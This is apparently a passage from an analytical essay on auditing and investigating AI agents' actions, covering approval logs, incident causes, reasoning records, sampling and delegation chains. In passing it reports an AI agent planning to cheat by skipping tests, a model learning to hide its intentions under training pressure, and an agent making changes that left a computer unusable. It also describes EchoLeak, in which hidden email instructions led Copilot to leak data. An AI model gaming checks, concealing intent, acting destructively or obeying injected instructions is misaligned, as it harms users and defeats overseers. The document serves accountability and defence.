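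Finally, the proof assumes an auditor who must never be wrong. Real auditors accept some risk of error, so an agent's own log can still be evidence of compliance, especially if earlier logs from the same harness have matched the gateway's. Anyone who relies on such a log should say that they are trusting the agent's team to have left nothing out.

### Starting from an incident

The verdict on tx-23 doesn't explain why the agent emailed a press address. An auditor checking the March claim can stop once it is contradicted, but an investigator who wants to prevent a repeat has to find out why the agent sent the email, which requires different evidence.

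Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes behind an accident. They divide the causes of agents' failures into three kinds. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent noticed, interpreted, decided or acted, though the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

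| Factor | Possible cause of tx-23 | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | An update let the agent treat a click in the chat window as a grant | The harness's version and change log, and the inputs and outputs of its approval step |
| Contextual | A document in the folder contained a hidden instruction to email the press | The text of every file the agent read |
| Cognitive | The agent confused a press contact with the outside lawyer | Alvarez's request, the model's replies and its reasoning text |

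None of this evidence is needed to show that tx-23 violated P-7, and even all of it together could not show that the other emails in March complied.

Some incidents don't break any existing rule. Ezell and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which a user gave an agent remote access to a computer, and the agent made changes that left the machine unusable. The user had granted the access, so checking the agent's permissions might not reveal a problem.

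Ezell and colleagues also examine EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These failures might need different repairs. To tell them apart and judge the fix, an investigator would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning text and the record of changes to Copilot's defences.

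An investigator may also need access to the same model version and settings to test whether a suspected cause can produce the failure. Such a test can show whether a hidden instruction in that document tends to make the agent email the press, but it cannot establish what happened on 6 March.

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what an organisation should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact versions of the model and system, and a description of the tools. The organisation would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, the errors each tool returned, how the agent gained access to each tool, and each tool's state before and after use. For a shopping tool, that state would include the contents of the basket.

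Keeping full records of an agent's tool use forever would be expensive and intrusive. One proposal is to keep them for a default period, which the organisation extends if an investigation becomes necessary. Agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions would justify longer periods. This is a sensible compromise, but some harm appears only after the default period has ended. If a provider has agreed to store no data, a full investigation could be impossible from the start.

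The list could go on indefinitely, since almost anything could turn out to be a cause. Ezell and colleagues have not tested whether investigators who have everything on it find causes more reliably. Starting from claims gives a more definite test of adequacy, because someone can say in advance which records would be enough. But it prepares a firm only for the questions the firm has thought of.

### Does reasoning text belong in the record?

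Nian and colleagues build their standard around actions that matter to a policy, such as tool calls and approvals, and do not require a record of everything inside the model. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave reasoning out of their recorder, but Ezell and colleagues want organisations to keep it. In their framework, reasoning text is one of the few kinds of evidence that can bear on all three types of cause. In one evaluation, for example, an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping software tests.

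Research shows that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. Using that reasoning to correct the model can make the mismatch worse. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model in training for reasoning about cheating, it could learn to hide its intentions.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the record's purpose is clear. A record without reasoning text can be adequate for checking P-7, but someone investigating tx-23 would want the text as a source of leads. If the text mentions an instruction in a particular document, the investigator can check that document. The firm should store reasoning text separately, let fewer people read it, and delete it sooner, and no one should base a finding on it alone.

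### What does a logged confirmation show?

The agent's log for tx-23 includes a confirmation under Alvarez's account at 15:40:05. The entry records a click in the agent's interface, not a grant. Zhao and colleagues point out that the IETF's current draft on agent identity says such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft requires a link to a grant from the authorization server.

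The request an agent sends might not match the one that was authorised. In *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, Munoz (2026) proposes a signed record with a fingerprint of the exact request the server authorised, followed by a second record with a fingerprint of the request the agent sent. If someone changed the recipient in between, the fingerprints would differ. The proposal is an individual draft by a software vendor's employee and is not a standard.

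Neither technique can show that Alvarez understood the request. This matters because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Zhao and colleagues note that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness.

The firm could get better evidence about staff attention by occasionally adding a harmless decoy to the approval queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, and tracking how often staff refuse it. This would be evidence about a person's habits more than about any single email. If staff approve nearly every decoy, the firm should stop describing its approvals as human review, even if staff really did give each one.

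The confirmation for tx-23 cannot meet P-7, but it could matter if the firm were deciding whether to discipline Alvarez for going around the approval system. Someone who clicked "confirm" may well have believed they were using that system. Fixing the interface would be wiser than disciplining Alvarez.

### How many emails should an auditor check?

Sampling is a poor way to check a claim about every email. Suppose the agent sent 2,000 emails in March and two violated P-7. A random sample of 100 would miss both about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would have to check about 1,550 emails.

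A sample can support a more modest claim. If 300 randomly chosen emails all complied, the auditor could say with about 95% confidence that at least 99% of the agent's emails did. That may be good enough for emails about meeting times but not for emails with confidential files, since as many as 20 of 2,000 files could still have been misdirected. The sample has to come from the gateway's log, not the agent's.

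Sampling is often unnecessary for rules like P-7 because software can compare recipients and hashes for all 2,000 emails. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a wider move among auditors towards testing whole populations with their own agents. They add that if someone has measured an automated auditor's performance, its report should include how many faults it catches and how often it raises false alarms. The false alarm rate is needed because an auditor that flags every email will catch every violation.

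People still need to check compliance with rules that software cannot apply reliably, such as a rule that emails reveal no more about a client than necessary. Checking a sample may be the only practical option. The firm can improve on a purely random sample by reading all emails to new recipients and a random selection of the rest. It should report the two groups separately, so that nobody mistakes the first group's error rate for the agent's overall rate.

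### Who bears the doubt when evidence is missing?

An auditor has no grant for tx-31, and the log that would show one is missing. Zhao and colleagues argue that reporting a violation would be wrong, because the grant may have existed. They would report the email as undecidable and the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

Calling a claim undecidable when the logs are missing is a fair description of the facts, but it creates a bad incentive if losing logs has no consequences. A firm whose logs show one bad email would have its claim contradicted, but if it lost those logs the claim would be undecidable, which sounds better, so careless or dishonest firms would come out ahead.

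Ghanem and Al-Bander put the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on the record. Under their rule "unknown scope is not coverage", a log that doesn't state what it covers can support conclusions only about what it contains. They also limit an AI auditor's score for technical independence to 1 out of 3 if a company won't disclose which model and other components the auditor shares with the agent it audits. Neither rule implies that anyone has committed a violation, only that coverage or independence hasn't been shown.

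That seems the right default for organisations, which choose what their systems log and how long to keep it. The firm should not be able to tell clients that a person approved every email if it cannot account for tx-31, and a contract could make the loss of a required log a breach in itself. But Alvarez is an employee and didn't choose the storage system, so a missing grant should not count against Alvarez in a disciplinary hearing. It can fairly count against the firm's claim and in favour of the person the firm accuses.

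### Tracing responsibility through several agents

Delegation makes this harder, and Zhao and colleagues leave it for later work. Suppose Alvarez asks the document agent to translate a contract. The document agent passes the job to a translation agency's agent, which uses an outside service that leaves a copy on a public web page. The chain of responsibility then includes the service, the agency's agent, the document agent and Alvarez.

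Nian and colleagues count how many links of such a chain an auditor can recover, starting from the party that carried out the action. If the agency's log identifies only the service and the agency's own agent, the auditor has two of the four links. Their main measure counts only complete chains, so the action is treated as untraced. This is strict but sensible, because the missing links include the person who made the request.

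Access tokens, the digital passes that agents present to outside services, can carry some of this information. Kasselman and colleagues describe a token with one field for the agent's identity and another for the user on whose behalf it acts. Those two fields are enough when the document agent contacts a service directly, but when a second agent is involved, the token has no field for the one in between. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the second agent receive a narrower permission that includes the chain of delegation so far, and that it attach this chain to its own requests.

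The record needs the content of every handover, not just the names, because a complete chain shows who took part but not who was at fault. Suppose Alvarez wrote "do not share this outside the agency", and the document agent left that sentence out when it passed on the job. If the agency's agent then shared the material outside the agency, it did nothing wrong by its own instructions. The auditor could find the omission only by comparing the instruction each party received with the one it passed on.

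Sometimes no single chain exists. If one agent removed the contract's confidentiality label and another published every unlabelled file, neither step alone would have caused the leak. Nian and colleagues suggest mapping such cases as a network of influences. They also list a problem that remains unsolved even in the simpler case. The firm, the agency and the service each hold part of the evidence, and each may be unwilling to show the others everything. For now, the firm's best protection is probably a contract, signed before the first job, that lets its auditor see the agency's entries for the firm's own work and requires the agency to get the same right from its suppliers.
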